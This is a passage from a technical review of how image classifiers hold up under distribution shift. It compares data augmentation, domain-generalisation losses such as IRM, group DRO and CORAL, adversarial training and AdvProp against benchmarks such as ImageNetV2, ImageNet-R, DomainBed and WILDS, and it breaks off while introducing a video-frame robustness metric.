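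The remaining disagreement is about which shifts should count. ImageNet-R is a natural shift by the usual definition, because its images are unmodified. But it tests whether a network trained on photographs can recognise objects in other media, such as an embroidered lighthouse, whereas ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet test whether it can recognise other photographs. There is good reason to use DeepAugment in a system that must read cartoons or signs, but the ImageNet-R results are much less relevant to a system that will receive only ordinary photographs.

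### Gains on YouTube stills

Taori and colleagues found another exception in their own data. Five of the 14 networks trained on corrupted images improve on both measures when tested on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust, which are single stills from YouTube videos.

| Training corruption | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | +4.8 | +5.0 |
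| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |

The last two gains in τ are smaller than the 2.7-point margin of error on this test set. The other three are larger, and all involve noise or JPEG compression. Online video is heavily compressed, and its stills often look grainy or blocky, so these networks may have trained on images similar to those in the test set. Taori and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

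These gains are somewhat uncertain, because the line fits this test set less well than the others and the five networks are the best of a larger group. The gains also do not carry over consistently to other natural shifts. On ImageNetV2 the JPEG network has a ρ of −0.21 and the noise network +0.21, both within the range of plain ResNet-50s. DeepAugment uses none of these corruptions directly, but on both sets of video stills it has about as much effective robustness as the network trained on four of the corruptions.

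### Whether the augmentation has to resemble the shift

Taori and colleagues found that, on synthetic test sets, training on one corruption protects a network against that corruption but, with a few exceptions, not against others. Their network trained on changes of colour saturation lost 1% of accuracy when they altered the saturation of test images, while a plain network lost 12%. On ImageNetV2, the saturation-trained network has a ρ of −0.27.

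The same pattern holds more loosely for the natural shifts. Renditions and blurred photographs differ from ordinary photographs in texture and fine detail, which AugMix, stylised training and DeepAugment all alter. French storefronts differ from American ones in architecture and shop design, which blurring, recolouring and repainting do not change, and none of these methods helped much there.

However, augmentations do not seem to need to imitate the test images closely. AugMix and DeepAugment use none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet both help with artificial and real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried Noise2Net, a variant of DeepAugment that distorts images with small networks whose weights are random. They did not design its output to look like the paintings or toys in ImageNet-R, but it reached 42.4% accuracy on that dataset, slightly above the original method's 42.2%.

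The augmentation that most directly imitates a change in the test images is not always the best choice. Random Erasure imitates partly hidden objects by deleting rectangles from training images. On the clothing images with heavy occlusion, it raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6, while stylised training, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. These differences are small, and both methods also improved the in-distribution score.

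The evidence fits the view that an augmentation helps when it varies the same broad property of the image, such as texture or sharpness, that the shift changes. This is hard to apply, because one must know in advance what will change. It may also explain why augmentations help so little on ImageNetV2 beyond what accuracy predicts. The ImageNetV2 photographs came from the same website as the original ImageNet ones, through nearly the same procedure, and no particular visual property separates the two sets.

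### Comparisons from 2025

Two later comparisons add evidence that augmentation raises accuracy under shift, but they do not overturn the earlier findings on effective robustness. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained or tested more than 100,000 models with 26 algorithms. Simple augmentations such as AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment performed best overall, ahead of methods designed specifically for generalising to new data.

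Their 168 pairs of training and test data cover a wider range than the ImageNet studies. In 165 of them, the team created the shift by choosing images according to known attributes, for example so that hair colour correlates with gender in the training set but not in the test set. Many of these pairs combine several shifts. The other three come from practical applications: animals photographed by camera traps in new places, satellite images from other regions and years, and tumour slides from other hospitals.

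The ranking reflects performance on the shifted data, so an augmentation could come first simply by making networks more accurate everywhere, with a ρ of zero. They also found that a model that does better under one shift tends to do better under others. This seems to contradict Basart's view that robustness has several dimensions, but the accuracy trend would produce the same pattern if some models were just better classifiers. Jeon and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Wiles and colleagues in which augmentation often helped a great deal, though the best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

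*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes a different condition for success, that an augmentation should sometimes produce images very close to the originals. The study compares five augmentations with plain training, testing the models on corrupted images, adversarial attacks, and two datasets, PACS and OfficeHome, whose images come in several styles. Every method that met the condition improved overall robustness. StyleAug, which never produces a near-copy, did not, and DeepAugment did well on ImageNet but poorly on the small CIFAR images. The StyleAug result is hard to reconcile with the 5.4 points that stylised training added on ImageNet-R, although an average over corruptions, attacks and changes of style can hide a gain on one particular shift.

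## Training losses designed for robustness

Some robustness interventions change the loss rather than the images. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training images and minimises the average loss over them. If the images come from several known sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, ERM ignores which source each image came from. Other losses use this information, on the theory that a pattern that varies among the training sources will probably fail on a new one. Papers on these losses call each source a domain.

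Taori and colleagues' study of 204 models included none trained with these losses, because no ready-made ImageNet models of that kind were available. ImageNet's training images also lack the domain labels that such losses use. The evidence therefore comes from other datasets. Most of it compares accuracy under the shift without fitting a trend to standard models, so it measures relative robustness (τ) but not effective robustness (ρ).

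### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network can classify nearly all of them by the colour of the ground, but fails on a cow on a beach. But if 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

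Their method, IRM, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. Finding them exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so in practice the team minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The sum runs over the training domains e. Φ is the network, Rₑ(Φ) is its average loss in domain e, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The gradient measures how fast the loss in that domain would change if the output were scaled slightly, which makes the network more or less confident. The gradient is zero if the network's confidence suits the domain. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

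In Colored MNIST, the team's test case, the penalty is meant to stop a network from relying on colour when it tells handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The team flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. No single level of confidence in colour suits both training domains, so a network incurs a penalty if it relies on colour but not if it relies on shape.

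Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that could not use colour, because it was trained on greyscale images, reached 73.0% on the test domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that IRM finds the invariant features covers only linear models, and it requires more training domains as the model's representation gets larger. They also had modest hopes for IRM in ordinary image classification. People label photographs by looking at them, so the relation between image and label should change little from one source to another. In a dialogue at the end of the paper, they suggest that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding in such cases.

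### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) addresses a different failure, in which a network does well on average but badly on some rare kind of image. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimise the loss of the worst one:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

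Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ(θ; x, y) is its loss on image x with label y, and E_g is the average over the training examples in group g. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that examples from that group have more influence on the next update.

Each group usually combines a label with a property that the network should not rely on. The team trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can do well on average by associating blond hair with women.

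A large network can fit every training image, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero under any objective. With standard settings on CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% accuracy in every training group but 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. Group DRO helped on this dataset only with early stopping or a much stronger penalty than usual on large weights.

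### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, acts on the network's features, the numbers in its later layers from which it computes the label. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add this term to the classification loss:

λ · (1 / 4d²) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F.

C_S and C_T are the feature covariance matrices of two domains. They measure how strongly each pair of features varies together. d is the number of features, ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries, and λ is again a weight. The term is meant to remove traces of the domain, such as a camera's colour cast, from the features. It cannot be used alone, because a network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same features.

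Sun and Saenko designed the method for an easier problem, where unlabelled images from the new domain are available during training. On photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, it raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. When no such images are available, researchers use a version that aligns the training domains with one another, matching their means as well as their covariances.

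Useful features can also differ between domains, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. If one wildlife camera photographs mostly deer and another mostly foxes, the features that distinguish the two animals will have different statistics at each camera, and CORAL will penalize the model for using those features.

### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such losses beat ordinary training under the same conditions. Both researchers had also worked on the IRM paper. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets. Two are versions of the MNIST digits, one coloured and one rotated. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet combine photographs with other styles such as paintings, clip art or sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has pictures from wildlife cameras in different places.

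The pair held out each domain in turn for testing and trained nine methods on the remaining ones. For every held-out domain, they tried each method with 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

Someone then has to choose among the 20 settings, and in real use nobody has labelled images from the new domain to choose with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

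- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** picks the settings that work best on training domains left out one at a time, then retrains on all of them.
- **The oracle** picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. They do not accept this as a valid benchmark, but it indicates how much better selection might help.

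The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains across the seven datasets. MMD, like CORAL, makes the features of different domains statistically similar.

| Method | Training-domain validation (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

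Under the first rule, CORAL was the best specialised method, beating ordinary training by 0.2 points. MMD had the largest lead under any rule, at 0.9 points. The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of loss, since using the oracle alone added 1.9 points to ordinary training.

Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published results the pair listed for four of the datasets, for example with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that specialised methods might improve with the same changes. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline.

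The selection rule affects how IRM compares with ordinary training most on Colored MNIST. Averaged over three runs, with each domain used once as the test domain, IRM scored 51.8% under the first rule and ordinary training scored 52.0%. Under the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Colour predicts the label well in the two original training domains, so networks that use colour score higher on validation images from those domains. The first rule therefore rejects the networks in which IRM's penalty worked.

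*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) objects that misleading validation sets may have lowered DomainBed's reported results for many methods. Giving every method the same number of trials may also slightly disadvantage IRM and CORAL, which have an extra penalty weight to tune. But on the five datasets other than the MNIST variants, even with oracle selection, the best method, CORAL, was only 0.3 points ahead of ordinary training, and IRM was about two points behind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its own settings. A loss that needs labelled test images to choose them is of little use on a domain where no such images are available.

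### Results on WILDS

Many of the shifts in DomainBed, such as the one from photographs to cartoons, are unlikely to occur in practice. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications and tested all three losses on them. They tuned each method on a validation set that was also shifted from the training data, such as photographs from a separate group of wildlife cameras, so the objection about misleading validation sets is weaker here.

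The table covers four of the six image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The scores are accuracies, except for iWildCam, which is scored by macro F1 to give rare and common species equal weight.

| Dataset and shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new wildlife cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
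| RxRx1, cell images from new experiments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW, later satellite images, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Across all six image datasets, CORAL is the only specialised method to beat ordinary training, and it does so only on the wildlife camera images, by 1.8 points. Scores for ordinary training there had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, so the lead may be real but is uncertain. On the tissue slides, the standard deviations are six to eight points, so the differences between methods mean little. IRM does much worse than ordinary training on the wildlife and cell images, by far more than chance would explain.

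Miller and colleagues later plotted many models on iWildCam and FMoW and found linear trends on both, but they mention no model trained with IRM, CORAL or group DRO when describing those experiments. They leave open whether robustness interventions can improve on ordinary training. The WILDS scores show that these losses rarely raise accuracy under a real shift, but they don't show where the resulting networks lie relative to the trend.

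### When the groups are known

CivilComments is the one WILDS dataset where losses designed for robustness improved on ordinary training. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the score is accuracy on the demographic group with the worst result. Every group appears in the training data, but the worst-performing one is a minority there. Ordinary training averaged 92.2% accuracy over all comments but only 56.0% on the worst group, which Group DRO raised to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also improved worst-group accuracy, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to the way they implemented the two methods, which sampled the minority group more often.

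The gain on CelebA is larger, and the photographs are unmodified. After tuning each method, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.8% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. If worst-group accuracy follows any upward-sloping trend with average accuracy, it should have fallen too, so effective robustness must have risen by at least 41 points.

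Much of the benefit comes from knowing which group each training example belongs to. Simply sampling every group equally often raised accuracy on CelebA's worst group to 83.3%, but it failed on a language task where group DRO still gained 11 points.

These results are good evidence that group DRO helps when someone can identify the property that misleads the network and label it in the training set. The labels need not be perfect, according to the team's supplementary experiments. But having labels does not guarantee a gain. FMoW has region labels and is scored by accuracy in the worst region, yet group DRO did slightly worse on it than ordinary training, perhaps because the test images also come from later years. For a shift like the one to ImageNetV2, nobody has identified groups of training images whose reweighting would help.

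### Pretrained models

DomainBed used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Newer models are pretrained on far more data, such as the huge collection of captioned web images that OpenAI used for CLIP. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features for PACS, pooling the training domains in the ordinary way. With a large version of CLIP, this classifier scored 98.59%, the same as a method that also used information about the domain. With a smaller version, the method that used domain information scored 0.09 points higher than the linear classifier.

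PACS may no longer test generalisation to a new domain for such models, because the original CLIP probably saw many drawings and paintings in training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP on natural images alone and found that its accuracy under distribution shift fell to about the level of ImageNet models. Domain-adversarial training, like CORAL, tries to make features from different domains indistinguishable. The 2025 paper found that it left CLIP less accurate than regular fine-tuning did.

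*Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a specialised method can still help. Its method merges models trained on different domains and averages 79.0%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training and 70.3% for CLIP without further training. The lead of 4.7 points over ordinary training is much larger than any average lead in DomainBed. However, the result comes from the method's developers, and earlier leads of this kind shrank when ordinary training received equal tuning. Merging models is also a different approach from the three losses, so the result is little evidence of how IRM, CORAL or group DRO would perform with CLIP.

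Research has partly moved away from training losses designed for robustness. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that recent methods rely less on explicitly aligning domains and more on the connection between images and text that CLIP has already learned, for instance through better text prompts.

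## Adversarial training on still images

Group DRO trains a network to do well on its worst group of training images. Adversarial training applies the same idea to each image separately, by training on its most harmful small perturbation. It works well against the attacks it was designed for: in the study by Taori and colleagues, a plain ResNet-50 averages 21% accuracy under the four PGD attacks, while ResNet-50s with the main kinds of adversarial or noise training average between 47% and 64%. However, these networks have much lower ImageNet accuracy than a plain network, and on new photographs they do little better than that accuracy predicts. They do much better than predicted on artistic renditions.

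### The objective and one round of the attack

Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its label, ℓ the loss, δ a perturbation and ε the limit on its size. The inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to lower the average of these losses.

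The norm ‖·‖ is usually l∞, which limits the change to each pixel value (4/255 allows four brightness steps), or l2, which limits the length of the whole change. Researchers call networks trained against either kind of change lp-robust.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. Suppose, in an invented example, that one pixel value in a photograph of a dog is 120, the limit is 4 and each step has size 3. A round could go as follows:

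1. The gradient shows that raising the value would increase the loss on "dog", so the value goes up to 123.
2. The gradient at the altered image has the same sign. Another step would bring the value to 126, which is more than 4 above the original, so PGD sets it to 124.
3. The gradient has now changed sign because the other pixels have moved too, and the value drops to 121.

The same happens to all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. Training then updates the network's weights to lower its loss on the altered image. The four recent networks that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were all trained with three image-altering steps. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass, as does the weight update, so three-step training takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.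 "Free" adversarial training saves time by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights.

### Randomised smoothing and AdvProp

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a worst case with random noise. The network f trains on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new image x, one runs f on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer:

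g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c, where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

This vote comes with a guarantee. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (probit(p_A) − probit(p_B))

can change the answer. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.64. The noise itself is strong. A σ of 0.25, the lowest level in the Taori study, is about 64 brightness steps.

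With AdvProp, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) aimed instead to raise accuracy on ordinary images by using adversarial images as additional training data (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*). They thought mixing adversarial and clean images usually fails because of batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch. Adversarial images produce different statistics from clean ones, so statistics computed over a mixture suit neither.

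AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones, and uses nearly all the other weights for both. It also uses the auxiliary set to create the adversarial images. It trains on the clean and adversarial losses together, then discards the auxiliary layers.

The extra passes mean that AdvProp takes a lot of compute. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) tested a version with a five-step attack and only 15 epochs (runs through the training set), to match the compute used in ordinary training. That version's accuracy fell to 66.8%.

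### Why it might help with new photographs

If no perturbation within a given size limit can change a network's answer, no natural change within that limit can either. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) therefore treats adversarial robustness as a lower bound on robustness to some common corruptions. For random noise, increasing the distance to the nearest harmful perturbation provably increases the amount of noise a network can tolerate.

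But two photographs of the same kind of object differ by far more than these limits allow. If a dark fence post is a few pixels further to the left, the pixel values along its edges can change by a hundred steps or more, compared with a limit of four. The guarantee doesn't cover such changes, and according to the same review, the norms used for adversarial examples do not match naturally occurring shifts.

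Any benefit on new photographs would therefore have to be indirect. Adversarial training forces a network to ignore faint pixel patterns that an attacker could reverse. Ignoring them should help on other test sets if the patterns are specific to ImageNet. But if they are useful on other test sets too, the network loses accuracy everywhere and should move down along the trend line without rising above it.

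### Results on ImageNetV2

Most of the networks do the latter. The first nine rows of the table are ResNet-50s. The last three are larger networks from one team that studied feature denoising, which adds blocks to smooth the network's internal signals, where adversarial perturbations show up as noise.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | −0.77 |
| Plain, baseline for smoothing | 75.7 | +0.31 |
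| Adversarial, l∞ limit 4/255 | 62.4 | +0.53 |
| Adversarial, l∞ limit 8/255 | 47.9 | +1.35 |
| "Free" adversarial | 60.5 | −0.03 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 70.3 | +0.28 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 64.2 | +0.04 |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 53.1 | +0.12 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (six networks) | 44.3 to 67.9 | −0.45 to +0.23 |
| Adversarial ResNet-152 | 62.3 | +0.58 |
| Adversarial ResNet-152, denoising | 65.3 | +0.38 |
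| Adversarial ResNeXt-101, denoising | 68.3 | −0.11 |

Smoothing allows the cleanest comparison because its baseline comes from the same team and differs in having no noise. All three noisy networks have a slightly lower ρ than this baseline, so the small positive values are not evidence of a benefit.

The two l∞ networks have the highest values among the ResNet-50s, but this probably has little to do with their resistance to attacks. The two semi-supervised ResNet-50s mentioned earlier were not designed for robustness, yet they have a higher ρ than the 4/255 network, almost +1, at similar ImageNet accuracy. The 8/255 network is less accurate than AlexNet, and few standard models are available in that range to determine where the line lies.

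Adversarial training reduces accuracy far more than it increases effective robustness. By the straight-line formula from Recht and colleagues, the 4/255 network would score about 50% on ImageNetV2 and the 8/255 network about 35%, compared with 63% or 64% for a plain ResNet-50. Their relative robustness is therefore roughly −14 and −29 points.

### AdvProp compared with AutoAugment

AdvProp avoids this loss. Xie and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on stylised images. But accuracy on ImageNet-A tends to rise eight points for each point gained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet gain alone would account for about 5.6 of the 7.0 points.

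The AdvProp networks that Taori and colleagues tested were also trained with AutoAugment, so comparing them with EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment alone gives a fair idea of what the adversarial images add.

| EfficientNet | ImageNet, AutoAugment (%) | ImageNet, with AdvProp (%) | ρ, AutoAugment | ρ, with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 78.7 | 78.5 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| B2 | 79.8 | 79.7 | +0.17 | −0.25 |
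| B3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| B4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| B5 | 83.6 | 84.3 | +0.25 | +0.51 |
| B6 | 84.1 | 84.8 | +0.14 | +0.75 |
| B7 | 84.3 | 85.1 | +0.32 | +0.66 |

AdvProp lowers ρ on ImageNetV2 in the two smallest networks. In the other five it raises ρ, by 0.3 points on average and 0.6 at most. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that the method works better in bigger networks. The consistent direction suggests a real effect. The larger networks also become more accurate on both test sets, so AdvProp meets both criteria, positive ρ and positive τ. But B6, the best case, gains only about 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, and about half of that comes from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

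### Renditions and sketches

Adversarial training has a much larger effect on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues found that one of the feature-denoising networks has a ρ of 22.7 there, the highest of any network without extra training data. Its τ is 5.7, so it is more accurate on renditions than its base network, even though the feature-denoising team's three networks score 9 to 16 points below comparable plain networks on ImageNet.

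The line predicts that a network with the robust network's ImageNet accuracy would score 17 points below the base network on renditions. The robust network instead scored 5.7 points above the base network, and ρ is the sum of these two differences, 22.7 points. Of those points, 17 offset the predicted drop from adversarial training, and only 5.7 are a net improvement.

All three networks from that team are close together on the ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch plots, with positive ρ and τ on both. One of them, the ResNet-152, has no denoising blocks, so adversarial training probably accounts for most of the gain.

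Other methods are more practical for renditions. An AdvProp network reaches 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy without extra data, with a ρ of 7.5. DeepAugment with AugMix has less than half the ρ of the denoising network, but it has a larger net gain on renditions and loses almost no accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Shape, texture and human judgement

A likely explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape. Small perturbations can easily disrupt a fine pattern such as fur but can hardly alter the outline of a dog. Paintings and embroideries also keep an object's outline while replacing its texture, so a network that relies on outlines should do well on them. Training on stylised images, which also discourages reliance on texture, helps on ImageNet-R too. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs with their textures intact, so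 relying less on texture would not help there.

This explanation is plausible, but the ImageNet-R scores alone can't confirm it, because renditions differ from photographs in more than texture. Taori and colleagues leave open how and why lp-robustness helps on renditions.

A broader version of the idea is that robust networks process images more like people do. Reznik and colleagues cite several findings in its favour, including that altering an image to change a robust network's response tends to affect human judgements of it too. In an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues with handwritten digits and tiny photographs, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people's judgements tended to match the robust network's.

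To test how far the similarity goes, Reznik and colleagues then used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of four robust ImageNet networks to favour different labels. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, since exactly one network of each pair agrees with any given answer, but none of the four was noticeably more human-like than the rest.

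Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure. On average, they agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Resisting small perturbations does not make a network categorize images as people do, though robust networks may still be more human-like than ordinary ones, which this experiment did not include.

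Evidence from transfer learning supports the more modest claim that adversarial training produces useful internal features. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) adapted robust and standard ImageNet networks to 12 other classification tasks, object detection and segmentation. The robust networks consistently matched or beat the standard ones despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. But transfer learning uses labelled examples from the new task, which can correct how a network uses its features, and no such examples are available when a network faces an unexpected shift.

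### Attacks on shifted photographs

Later benchmarks test whether models that resist attacks still do so after a distribution shift. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 correlates with accuracy under attack on shifted versions of that dataset. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 706 robust models. Its natural shifts for ImageNet are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and it also includes 15 kinds of corruption.

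OODRobustBench found strong linear trends under many shifts, both for ordinary accuracy and for accuracy under attack. The second trend doesn't simply follow from the first, because accuracy and robustness tend to move in opposite directions on the original test set, according to the project page. These trends cover only robust models, so they can't show whether such models lie above the trend for standard models.

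The protection weakens considerably under shift. For the ImageNet models, accuracy under attack falls by an average of 27 points on the shifted images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in the main table drops from 70.7% to 44.4%, while the least robust drops from 43.3% to 25.3%, so part of the progress on the original test set does not carry over to shifted images. Extrapolating the trend, Li and colleagues predicted that existing methods would reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet images. Extra data, augmentation, newer architectures and larger models moved results little or not at all relative to this trend, although a few variants of adversarial training showed promise.

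*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, also reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Lower ordinary accuracy may be enough to explain this trade-off, since less accurate networks usually also do worse on natural shifts.

### The cost in current models

How much accuracy a network loses depends on how large a perturbation it is trained to resist. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with increasing perturbation limits. A ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with ordinary training, 79.3% at the smallest limit (0.25), 74.3% at a limit of 1 and 69.9% at 3. Training at the smallest limit also raised accuracy under attack from 45.9% to 73.6%, without reducing accuracy on unperturbed images.

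At the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but by less than it used to. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 ImageNet models listed by RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, ranging from 20.5 points below to 0.4 above. Their mean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year in the ranking. The most robust, a large transformer named MeanSparse Swin-L, scores 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% under attack.

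Better architectures and training recipes explain some of this progress. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust models, an improved recipe raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 5.1 points over the "free" method, and a Swin-B transformer reached 75.05%. The average gap of 8.5 points may be an underestimate, because Bunzel took several baselines from networks trained with their original recipes, while many newer robust networks were trained longer and with stronger augmentation.

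Neither Bunzel nor Li and colleagues report effective robustness relative to standard models, so the best current networks could lie further above the line than those of 2020. But they would need to lie very far above it to be the better choice for ordinary photographs. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11 for ImageNetV2, so a network that loses 8.5 points on the original test set is expected to lose about 9.5 on the new one. A robust network would therefore need a ρ of about +9.5 to match its ordinary counterpart on ImageNetV2, and the highest value among the adversarially trained networks in the table above is +1.35.

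## Small changes between video frames

Adversarial training aims to keep a classifier's prediction the same under small artificial changes to an image. Small changes also occur naturally between consecutive video frames, such as when an animal turns its head slightly or a handheld camera shakes. The two frames look the same to a person, but a classifier may label the first a fox and the second a sheep.

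Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured how often small changes between video frames change a classifier's answer. The paper's final version, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021), explains why it matters. Software can average a classifier's answers over several frames of recorded video, but on a live feed this causes a delay, which is dangerous in a self-driving car.

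### Choosing frames that look alike

The team started from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. From each video they picked one anchor frame at random and included the ten frames before it and the ten after it, about 0.3 seconds in each direction.

Even frames this close together can differ a lot if the camera or the object moves fast, so four expert annotators compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor. They looked at one pair at a time because people often miss large changes when they view a whole series. They rejected a pair if it showed significant motion, blur or a change of background, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They then reviewed all the rejected and doubtful pairs together and kept only those that a strict majority judged similar.

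| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor frames reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchor frames kept | 1,109 | 2,030 |
| Frame pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Frame pairs kept | 21,070 | 36,827 |

The annotators also added missing labels to 834 (41%) of the YTBB-Robust anchors. A classifier's answer counts as correct if it matches any of a frame's labels.

Taori and colleagues report 2,530 YTBB-Robust anchors, but the correct number is probably 2,030, which matches their total of 3,139 for the two sets. With 2,030 anchors, the 99.5% margin of error on an accuracy is about three percentage points.

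### Scoring the worst frame

The team's metric is called pm-k, for "plus or minus k" frames. It counts an anchor as correct only if the classifier is right on every approved frame within k steps of it:

acc_pm-k = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ max over b in N_k(aᵢ) of L(f(b), yᵢ).

Here n is the number of anchors, aᵢ is an anchor with label yᵢ, and N_k(aᵢ) is the set of approved frames around it. L is 1 if the classifier f is wrong and 0 otherwise. The maximum resembles the one in adversarial training, but it is taken over at most about 20 real frames. With k = 0, the metric is ordinary accuracy on the anchors.

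The following invented example has four clips and k = 2.

| True label | −2 | −1 | Anchor | +1 | +2 | pm-0 | pm-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | right | right |
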